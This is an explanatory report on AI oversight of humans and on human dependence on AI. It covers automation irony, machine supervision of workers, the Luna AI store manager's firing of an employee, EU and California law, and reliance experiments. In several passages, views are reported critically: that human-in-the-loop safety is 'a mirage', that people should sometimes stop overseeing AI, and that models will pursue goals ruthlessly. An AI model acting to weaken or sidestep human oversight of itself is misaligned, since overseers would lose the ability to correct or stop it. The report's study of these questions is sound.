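# Whether AI systems should oversee humans, and whether dependence on AI erodes human autonomy

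## The two questions and their main terms

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and have some power to question, correct or stop it. Most rules for AI rely on this arrangement. The European Union's AI Act, the first major law on AI, requires human oversight for every system it classes as high-risk, and many companies promise that a person reviews their systems' output before it reaches a customer. There are two disputes about this arrangement, one over who should supervise whom and the other over what happens to people who rely on AI for a long time.

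The first question is whether an AI system should ever have the power to correct, stop or direct people. Because of the word "ever", one acceptable case is enough for a yes. A car that brakes by itself when the driver has missed an obstacle replaces the driver's decision with a machine's, so anyone who accepts automatic braking accepts a small version of this power. People still disagree about larger powers, such as blocking a doctor's prescription or telling an official which ruling to change, and about what would justify giving them to a machine.

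The second question is whether depending on AI makes people less self-governing. The answer depends partly on whether people lose skill and judgment when a system does their work, and partly on what self-government is. Someone who cannot read without glasses may run her own life as well as anyone, so dependence alone does not show that a person is less self-governing. Answering one of the report's two questions does not answer the other. A person can welcome a machine that catches surgeons' mistakes and still worry about students who let a machine write their essays.

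### Oversight and control

Oversight, or supervision, in the broad sense means watching another's decisions with some power to question, correct or stop them. In human oversight a person supervises an AI system, while in machine oversight an AI system supervises a person's decisions or conduct. To override is to substitute one's own decision for that of the party who was supposed to decide. Either side can do this. For example, a doctor overrides a system by rejecting its finding, and an automatic brake overrides the driver.

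Some writers use "oversight" more narrowly. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) compared how writers on management and on AI use "oversight" and "control", found the two badly confused, and proposed a distinction. In their terms, control means preventing failures before or while a system operates, for instance by programming limits into it. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and means detecting failures, repairing them or giving someone a reason to avoid the next one. A hospital exercises control when it bars an image-reading system from reporting on children's scans, and oversight when it compares last month's reports with what the patients turned out to have.

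Oversight and control overlap. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active" oversight, in which people monitor a system as it runs and step in, and they concede that oversight can prevent harm only if some means of control is available. In their example, a human inspector works at the end of a factory line. The same inspector oversees the line if managers treat her as a separate check, but is part of its controls if they treat her and the line as one system. The broad sense of oversight therefore suits the two questions better, since a radiologist who stops a wrong report and an auditor who finds it a month later are both supervising.

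The difference in timing still matters, and it matters more when AI systems oversee humans. A system that reviews doctors' past decisions and reports to the hospital board has far less power over them than one that can block an order before a nurse carries it out. Both would need to be able to tell when something has gone wrong, which Manheim and Homewood treat as the basic condition of all oversight.

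### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. For example, an AI system might read chest X-rays and write a report on each one. A radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, is *in the loop* if no report leaves the department until she signs it. She is *on the loop* if the system sends out reports by itself while she watches and can hold one back or change it. She is *out of the loop* if the reports go out and she never sees the images.

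*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the first two by cause and effect. When a person is in the loop, the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. When she is on the loop, the process runs to its end by default, but she can change its course. If a radiologist is away, for example, reports pile up in the first case and go out unchecked in the second.

A required signature is therefore not enough for oversight. A doctor who clicks "approve" on every report without looking at the image acts as a gate but does not supervise the system. Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if they are prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy regulator for its own institutions, takes a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025),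 where human involvement counts as meaningful only if it improves the decisions. So saying that "there is a human in the loop" gives little information by itself, and people's record of supervising machines gives some reason to ask for more.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, gives the usual reason for leaving people out altogether: in some situations, such as collision detection, they lack the expertise, local knowledge or reaction time to respond well. In radiology, Hughes (2026), in the trade article *In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop*, describes ChestLink, a product that clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist unless the software flags uncertainty. How much of the work it takes over is unclear. Hughes gives 40 to 80% of cases at the sites that use it, while *Beyond autonomy*, an article on AI in medicine, gives 36.4% of *normal* cases,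 which must be an even smaller share of all cases.

The wider evidence on such systems is just as uneven. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, pooled 11 studies in which software sorted chest X-rays without a radiologist. The share it sorted ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. Overall, it identified 97.8% of the abnormal images, but in one Indian dataset of about a million X-rays it classified 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal images as normal. Without a radiologist, nobody would have looked at those images again. Vasilev and colleagues judge the technology ready for clinical use, which seems generous because only two of the 11 studies followed patients' images as they came in, and the one with the best results was the lead author's own.

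Even in such a department, somebody decides in advance which images the system may clear, and somebody checks samples or logs afterwards. Baum and Laux count both as ways of being on the loop that apply to the whole process rather than to a single decision. One person can also hold several positions at once. The driver in their example must confirm each lane change, may override the car's chosen route, and cannot react in time to its emergency braking. It therefore helps to specify which decision is meant before asking what position a person holds.

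### Reliance, dependence and autonomy

Reliance is acting on a system's output. It is appropriate when a person follows the correct outputs and rejects the wrong ones. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat appropriate reliance as the most demanding of three standards for human oversight, above taking over when the system fails and spotting its errors. Over-reliance is following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Suppose software scores brain scans for the probability of bleeding. A doctor over-relies by sending a patient home on a low score when the scan plainly shows blood, and under-relies by dismissing a correct warning.

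A person or organisation depends on a system when they cannot do without it, or could do so only with great difficulty or loss. Dependence is a lasting condition, unlike reliance, which happens on a particular occasion. A hospital that has dismissed half its radiologists depends on its software even if the remaining half read scans as well as before.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a system did the work from which the person would have learned it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, raise both possibilities for users of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The two probably call for different remedies, because someone who has lost a skill can practise it again, but someone who never learned it has nothing to refresh and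 may not notice what is missing.

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and judgments. Engineers also call a machine autonomous when it runs without a person, but the worry about dependence concerns the autonomy of people. Philosophers disagree about what makes a judgment one's own, but on most views losing a skill is not the same as losing autonomy. A radiologist who can no longer read a scan without an AI system has lost a skill. Whether she is also less autonomous depends on other facts, such as whether she can still judge when to trust the system and whether she could choose to work without it.

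### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper on process plants and aircraft, is the best-known account of how machines wear down the people who supervise them. It starts from the work left to people. Engineers automate whatever they know how to automate, and the operator gets the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

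Taking over when an automated system fails requires both manual skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. People learn how the plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows, and they recall this knowledge more easily the more they use it. Both the skill and the knowledge fade without practice, so a former expert who has only been watching the system may be close to a beginner when it fails. The job is also especially hard at that point, because something unusual has gone wrong and there is no time to get a feel for the state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel.

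The irony is that automating routine work removes the practice a supervisor needs for non-routine work. Making the system more reliable worsens the problem, because an operator has even fewer occasions to learn when the system seldom fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

Bainbridge also called the human monitor's task impossible, for a reason that training does not address. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough for the task, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the operator and the computer disagree.

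Her paper argues from a handful of earlier studies and does not measure how fast skills decay. Its conclusions about control rooms, where a failure may leave only seconds to respond, may not hold for people who review documents at a desk. Mitchell and colleagues think the conclusions carry over to AI agents, though they refer to "emerging evidence". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI instead of writing them, and raises the question of when the lawyer stops noticing a strategic omission. The article does not answer this question, which is one for research on skill loss. Still, it is plausible that people who stop doing the work get worse at checking it, wherever checking requires the same skill.

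Where the mechanism does operate, it connects the two questions, because people can cite the same loss of skill to support opposite conclusions. Some argue that because supervisors of machines lose the ability to supervise while the machines keep improving, the machine should do the supervising in some settings. Others conclude that people should stop handing over the work that maintains this ability. The loss of skill alone doesn't establish either conclusion. The case for machine oversight also requires that the machine would really supervise better, and that supervising better is a good enough reason for it to hold that power. The case against dependence also requires that the skill is worth what it takes to maintain, either because people catch errors that machines miss or because exercising it is part of running one's own life. The first argument also risks circularity. If people supervise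 badly because a machine took over their practice, their failings are partly a result of the policy that those failings are supposed to justify.

Bainbridge's paper also describes an arrangement that fits neither argument neatly. In the last part, she considers computers that guard against the operator's mistakes, from simple interlocks to a proposal for tracking the operator's eyes to check that they scan the right instruments. This is machine oversight, but the person still does the work and so stays in practice. However, people may not stay careful when they know the computer will catch their mistakes.

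The drafters of the EU's AI Act, and many others, want people to supervise AI wherever the stakes are high. Mitchell and colleagues share that aim but hold that current designs defeat it, and they ask developers and employers to protect the overseer's attention and skill. Other authors see human lapses as a reason to let machines supervise people in some settings, provided that the machine can give a faithful explanation, which reports what actually produced its decision rather than merely sounding plausible. Some opponents reply that good judgment does not amount to authority, which is a right to direct others that gives them a duty to comply. Others object to domination, which is being subject to a power that can interfere at will, even if it never does. On dependence, optimists see AI as one more tool that frees people for things they care about more. Pessimists expect it to weaken skill,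 judgment and self-government until later generations cannot manage without it or refuse it. Some of them fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society as AI replaces them step by step in the economy, culture and the state.

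## What it means for a machine to supervise a person

Machines already supervise people in cars, courts, cockpits and warehouses, with very different amounts of power. The table sorts them into six grades.

| Grade | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Logs a person's conduct so that someone can act on it | Scanners in Amazon's French warehouses |
| Warning | Alerts the person to a mistake | Speed assistance in new European cars |
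| Demanding reasons | Makes the person justify a departure from what it expects | Case-comparison software in Chinese courts |
| Taking over | Replaces the person's action for a moment | Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system in fighter jets |
| Directing | Decides what the person does next | Delivery and ride-hailing apps; a shop run by an AI agent |
| Sanctioning | Penalises the person | Suspension of drivers' accounts at Uber |

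For each grade, it helps to ask who set the rule the machine applies, whether the person can refuse, and who is responsible for errors. The grades are only roughly ordered by power. A jet that pulls itself out of a dive overrides its pilot completely, but only for a few seconds, while an app that assigns deliveries shapes a courier's whole working day. Some of these systems are simple. A speed warning needs little more than a camera and a map, and not everyone would call it AI, but it still checks a person's conduct against a rule.

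### Systems that leave the decision to the person

Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that log the items they handle. According to a December 2023 decision by the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, the system reported an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and also reported pauses of ten minutes or more. Amazon set these thresholds, and a worker could hardly refuse the scanner and keep the job. The CNIL held Amazon responsible for the system and fined it for excessive monitoring, a decision the company disputed.

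Recording what people do counts as oversight only if someone or something acts on the record, because a record alone doesn't stop anyone. In a warehouse, a manager usually does this. A second program can also do it, and then the whole process, from monitoring to penalty, may happen without a human supervisor.

Intelligent speed assistance, which EU law has required in all new cars since July 2024, goes one step further and warns the driver when the car exceeds the speed limit. The system gets the limit from road signs, a digital map or both, and its warning may be a sound or resistance in the accelerator pedal. Legislators set the rule. The driver can press through the resistance or switch the system off, although it turns back on the next time the car starts. The driver is also responsible for errors, and still gets the ticket for speeding if the system misread a sign.

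Courts in China's Jiangsu province have used a platform that compares a judge's proposed sentence with sentences in similar past cases and raises an alert when the gap is large. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post, citing an article by an official of the Supreme People's Court, reported that Chinese judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. Court administrators set this rule, but the standard the software applies comes from other judges' past decisions.

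It is less clear whether a Chinese judge can refuse. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion under which AI output is only a reference, judges may choose whether to use it, and judges are responsible for their rulings. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to consult the system on every case, and practice probably differs between courts. Even if a judge is free to depart from the recommendation, doing so takes time and attracts attention. A tired judge with many cases might well follow a recommendation that she would have rejected if both choices took the same effort.

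### Systems that decide for the person

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on American F-16 fighters since 2014. It predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has not reacted by almost the last moment when the jet could still avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and gives control back. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled his jet out of a dive while he was unconscious. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

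Engineers from the Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin set the rule for Auto GCAS. Their first aim was that the system do no harm, their second that it not get in the pilot's way, and their third that it avoid the ground. Pilots can override it or switch it off unless they are unconscious or otherwise unable to act. If it misfires, the Air Force and the manufacturer have to deal with it like any other fault in the aircraft. Auto GCAS is probably the easiest case of machine oversight to accept, because the pilot wants to avoid the crash it is designed to prevent and has no time to discuss it. A courier and a delivery company do not generally share the same aims, and they usually have time to discuss a decision.

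Delivery and ride-hailing apps direct people. The company sets the rules its software uses to choose which courier to offer an order. Workers can often decline, but that freedom means little if declining hurts them. Human Rights Watch's statement *EU* (2026) draws on research in the United States and a dozen other countries, where some workers described how bonuses, ratings and other algorithmic pressures led them to accept unsafe work. Others waited without pay for 30 to 50% of their working hours. When the software's decisions harm a worker, the worker usually suffers the harm first and has to dispute the decision with the company afterwards.

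In 2026 a San Francisco start-up called Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave the agent $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. The agent, named Luna and built on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, so it records its employees as well as directing them. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, also lists hiring and scheduling among Luna's powers, although an AI agent's own description is weak evidence of what it is allowed to do.

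Unlike the other examples, Luna wrote some of the rules itself. When people at Andon Labs asked whether the shop had basic rules for its employees, there were none, and Luna immediately drafted a full handbook. Staff can refuse by quitting, but that means losing their income. Felix Carson, an employee, called the arrangement "nauseating" but added that he needed the work, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, which cites an interview in Time magazine. Andon Labs answers for errors because it formally employs everyone in the shop. It guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection (Fortune, 2026).

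People who take orders from a machine may also end up correcting it. Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm on similar lines, with an agent called Mona. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relays the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas started a shelf called the "Hall of Shame" for its stranger purchases. They could spot these mistakes because they knew kitchen work. A courier who sees one order at a time can't judge in the same way how the app divides the work.

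The highest grade is sanctioning. Uber, the ride-hailing company, has closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud, and a driver without an account cannot work through the app. Uber sets the rule, and a driver can contest the penalty only after it is imposed. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by several drivers whom Uber had cut off. Uber argued that its employees had made the decisions. The court was not convinced that the employees' role had been much more than symbolic, and it treated the dismissals as automated decisions, which European data protection law permits only under narrow conditions. Uber had to answer for the errors only because the drivers sued and the court examined what its employees had actually done.

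### Advice, automation and managers with software

These examples help separate machine oversight from three things that resemble it, the closest of which is advice. A navigation app that suggests a turn has no power over a driver, who can ignore it without consequence. A speed warning is close to advice, since the driver can silence it, but it responds to something the driver is doing wrong and keeps repeating. The Chinese software is more than advice once a judge has to explain to someone why they departed from it. Whether a machine oversees a person therefore depends partly on whether the person can refuse, what happens to them if they do, and who finds out.

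Automation differs from machine oversight because it leaves no human decision to supervise. An autopilot flies the plane instead of the pilot, while Auto GCAS leaves the pilot flying and takes control only to prevent a crash into the ground. Software that clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist automates part of radiology. It would supervise radiologists if it checked their reports against the images and held back any that did not match. One product could do both jobs in the same hospital.

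The hardest distinction is between a machine that supervises people and a human manager who uses AI as a tool. Suppose a manager receives a weekly list of employees whom software rates as unproductive. If she looks into each case and often disagrees, she is supervising the employees, using the software as a tool. If she fires everyone on the list without looking, the software in effect makes the decision. Because her job title is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires knowing what happens when the software is wrong.

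It makes sense to call the machine the supervisor of an individual case, while people remain responsible for the rule and for choosing to let a machine apply it. A parliament that passes a speed limit doesn't judge whether a particular driver is going too fast on a particular road. The machine does, and often nobody else looks at the case. One could still argue that in nearly all these cases people supervise people through machines, as Parliament supervises drivers through a beeping dashboard and Uber supervises drivers through its fraud software. This is partly right, and it explains why a person or a company always answers for the errors.

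In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna, an AI manager, had fired an employee and that this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Russian magazine Профиль, in *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, notes that software had dismissed people before, mostly gig workers, so what was new was that a language model acted as the manager. The firing looks different depending on how closely one follows the conversation that led to it.

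The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna's handbook provided for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and possible dismissal if the lateness continued. The handbook then dropped out of the agent's working memory. Stan reports that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months, though employees told Time that it also reassured people who came in late. When someone at Andon Labs eventually prompted it to search its memory for the rules, its first recommendation was still a formal warning.

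The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* describes what happened next, citing logs that Time obtained. The staff member told Luna that there had already been several offline conversations about the lateness, complained that something seemed to go wrong on every shift the employee worked, and asked it to consider whether this was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended firing the employee. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, acknowledged that the question was leading and signalled the outcome he wanted. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

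On this account, the firing is a poor example of a machine penalizing a person. A human started the process, implicitly rejected a milder answer and made the final decision. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. That result would be more informative if the replays had left out the leading question, but it is unclear from the published reports whether they did. Andon Labs also has a stake in the story. Its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that humans in the loop provide "a mirage".

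The case shows that an AI manager can fail by being too lenient. Petersson said a human manager would have acted much earlier, and Carson agreed. The shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, which Petersson attributed partly to Luna's management. Leniency towards one employee can also be unfair to the others who cover for him. Petersson expects this leniency to fade in future models because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, but that prediction can't be tested with one shop.

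### Algorithmic management and its effects on workers

Few employers have an agent like Luna, but many practise algorithmic management, which means using software for some or all of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, monitoring people and evaluating them. The best figures on how many do so come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), which reports on an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with 79% in the European countries and 40% in Japan. American firms were also more likely than European ones to use the tools to monitor or evaluate workers.

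These percentages probably overstate how much machine oversight exists. A firm counts if it has just one tool, whether that tool draws up a rota or scores people's performance, and most of the tools presumably help a manager who still decides. The managers surveyed generally thought the software improved their decisions, but 28% worried that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong one, and 27% had trouble following its logic. Managers are supposed to use the software as an instrument, but one who cannot follow the logic of a recommendation will find it hard to reject it for a good reason. Some managers (27%) were also concerned that the tools did not protect workers' physical and mental health well enough.

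The OECD surveyed managers, who may see less of the harm than the people they manage. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), an Italian report based on the news site EUobserver, cites a finding by the EU agency Eurofound that over 40% of platform workers, who get jobs through an app, reported invasive surveillance, limited autonomy in their work and tasks turned into games. Human Rights Watch cites harsher conditions in a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, published in March 2026. They worked 63 hours a week on average for less than €4 an hour after expenses.

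It is hard to tell how much of this hardship the software causes. Couriers might be poorly paid and overworked under a human dispatcher too, especially when the company treats them as self-employed and owes them no minimum wage. Comparing app couriers with office workers would confuse the effects of the software with those of the contract. An experiment can separate the two by keeping the job the same and changing only whether a person or software supervises it.

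*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four studies with 1,195 participants in total. In the first, 107 people recalled times when a person or an algorithm had monitored them. In the next two, 157 and 117 people came up with ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or a supposed AI watched over a video call. Partway through, the watcher told them they were not producing enough ideas and should try harder. In the last study, 814 people imagined working in a call centre that monitored their calls.

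In three of the four studies, people who believed an algorithm was watching them felt less autonomous than those who believed a person was. In the theme-park studies, they also produced fewer ideas and criticised the surveillance more. In one of these, more than 30% of participants watched by AI criticised it, compared with about 7% of those watched by a person. In the recall and call-centre studies, they said they were more inclined to resist. Both watchers in the theme-park studies gave the same message about effort, so the difference came from what participants believed about the watcher.

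The call-centre study also tested a remedy. Some participants read that the algorithm would evaluate their performance, and others that it would give them feedback to help them improve. Those who read the second description felt less loss of autonomy and had less intention to resist. People seem to object partly to being judged by a machine, and less to being watched. If that is right, a warning system may meet much less resistance than a scoring system that uses the same sensors.

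These results are limited because the theme-park sessions were short, the participants had no wages at stake, and the call-centre job was imaginary. Over months, people might get used to an algorithm or come to resent it more. The studies also measured how autonomous people felt, not whether they governed their lives by their own values. A worker might feel free under a system that steers her without her noticing, or feel watched by one that doesn't change what she does. Still, the fall in output is a problem for employers, who usually install monitoring to raise it.

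### The EU Platform Work Directive

Laws on machine supervision have mostly dealt with its strongest form, in which a machine's decision can lead to someone losing their job. The main EU law is the Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, which covers work organised through apps, such as deliveries, taxi rides, cleaning, care and translation. The European Commission estimates that about 43 million people in the EU do such work and that roughly one in five of them is wrongly classified as self-employed.

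The directive requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must also tell workers how automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers can have a person review significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions. These protections regulate how platforms use software to direct and sanction workers, but software may still assign deliveries.

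Other provisions bar platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, and from collecting personal data while the worker is off duty, according to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025), a law firm's summary. Platforms also may not use data to predict whether someone will join a union. Before introducing such a system or changing it substantially, they must inform and consult workers' representatives. This gives workers some say over the rule itself, which they lack in most of the examples above.

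The directive also makes it easier for platform workers to count as employees. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship, and the platform must prove otherwise. Automated monitoring and decision-making count as evidence of that control, whatever the contract calls the relationship (The Legal 500, *The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). For contracts that existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

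That was also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law, and most missed it. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444, reports EUobserver's count that Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so in time. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. As of late November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft.

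A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so a courier in Berlin cannot yet rely on the new rules against a platform. The older data protection law that helped the drivers in Amsterdam still applies. The Commission can open proceedings against late states, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine them, as it did in 2025 when it fined Germany €34 million for transposing a directive on whistle-blowers late. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, quoted by Europinione, found the delays unsurprising in countries with recent or coming elections. She was more worried about the Czech Republic, where she saw a serious risk of the government using the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken labour law in other sectors.

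### California's law on firing

California took a narrower approach with Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the system's output or other information such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The law covers any software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment and has a material effect on people, so both attendance trackers and language models may qualify.

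In an example from the National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks the file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer cannot discipline her based on the flag. An employer that relied primarily on such a system must tell the employee so in writing, state that a person corroborated the result, and name someone to contact. On request, the employer must describe the data about her that the system used. California's labor commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law.

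That article gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, but the more detailed accounts give 1 July 2027. One of them, the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, also describes a companion law, AB 1883. From January 2027, that law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer people's emotional states or collect data on their nervous systems. Like the European ban on processing emotional data, it limits what a machine may record, regardless of how the data is later used.

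The No Robo Bosses Act is a narrower version of a bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and protected independent contractors. Newsom objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as Elletson reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025). The narrower law leaves out gig workers whom companies treat as contractors, whereas the European directive starts with them. This is a large omission, since drivers and couriers are the people whom software most often suspends.

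The reach of the duty to corroborate will depend largely on the word "primarily", which the statute does not define. An employer could avoid the duty by claiming that a score was one factor among several, and a court would have to decide how much weight the score had carried. Corroboration may also catch fewer errors than it seems to. A reviewer who checks an absence report against the time-clock data behind it will miss an error in the time clock, which only the employee's file or a conversation would reveal. The law allows reviewers to use those other sources but does not require it.

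The dismissal at Andon Market would probably have been lawful under this statute. People reviewed Luna's recommendation, and 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts are easy to verify, so Andon Labs would mainly have had to add a written notice. The statute would still have allowed Luna to hire staff, set their shifts and write the handbook it used to judge them.

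## How well people supervise machines, and what follows if they do it badly

California's law and the Platform Work Directive both depend on a person noticing when the software is wrong. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people work with AI systems. People with an AI's help usually do better than people alone, but often worse than the AI alone. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that people are so bad at overseeing AI that they should sometimes stop doing it. He is probably right about some cases, and simple arithmetic helps to identify them.

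### How experiments measure reliance

People can rely on a system too much (over-reliance) or too little (under-reliance). *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person may rely on a system she doesn't much trust because she is short of time or wants less work.

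Over-reliance can come from automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence, even when the evidence is at hand. It can also come from time pressure. A doctor may accept a wrong finding because forty other scans are waiting, even if she has no such bias. More time would help her, but it might not help a colleague who never thinks of checking.

To measure reliance, researchers need questions whose answers they know and an AI that answers some of them incorrectly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment with mazes. In the easy and medium versions, participants answered 30 questions with help from an AI that was wrong on six of them, chosen at random. A participant who accepts three of the six wrong answers over-relies half the time, and one who rejects six of the 24 correct answers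 under-relies a quarter of the time.

In other experiments, participants answer once before seeing advice and again afterwards, so researchers can tell who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) used this design. In all four of its datasets, participants answered more accurately after seeing advice, whether it came from a human or an AI.

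The choice of questions strongly affects what such an experiment can find. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the AI available, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence nearly doubled, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, participants followed the AI less and answered more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without an AI.

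That experiment shows how readily people accept wrong advice, but it can't show that accepting advice is a bad policy. Someone who always follows an AI that is right nine times in ten would fail every question Marcoccia and her co-authors set, but will do well overall.

People also sometimes rely on machines too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although the two will often reflect the same features of the scan.

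### Teams of people and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known attempt to combine such results. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results from different tests, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

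People working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments in the collection shows the contrast well, because the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same throughout. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This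 is only a hypothesis, but it is plausible, because spotting a wrong answer usually takes some of the skill needed to find the right one.

Organisations have the most reason to install AI where it outperforms their staff, but that is also where a human reviewer is most likely to make the results worse.

The loss may not be universal. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In open-ended tasks such as writing, the combination tended to do better than either alone, though not significantly. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an article on overseeing advanced AI, reports that Vaccaro and her co-authors found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have given some hope that the problem was going away.

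Newer evidence doesn't support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is less secure because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself, so it rests on 171 results, compared with 1,955 for the first.

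Some of the newest evidence on how well people supervise AI comes from *AutoAnalysis*, for which lightly supervised AI agents did nearly all the work, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The authors checked 30 papers at each of three stages and had an agent from a different model family check more. They warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

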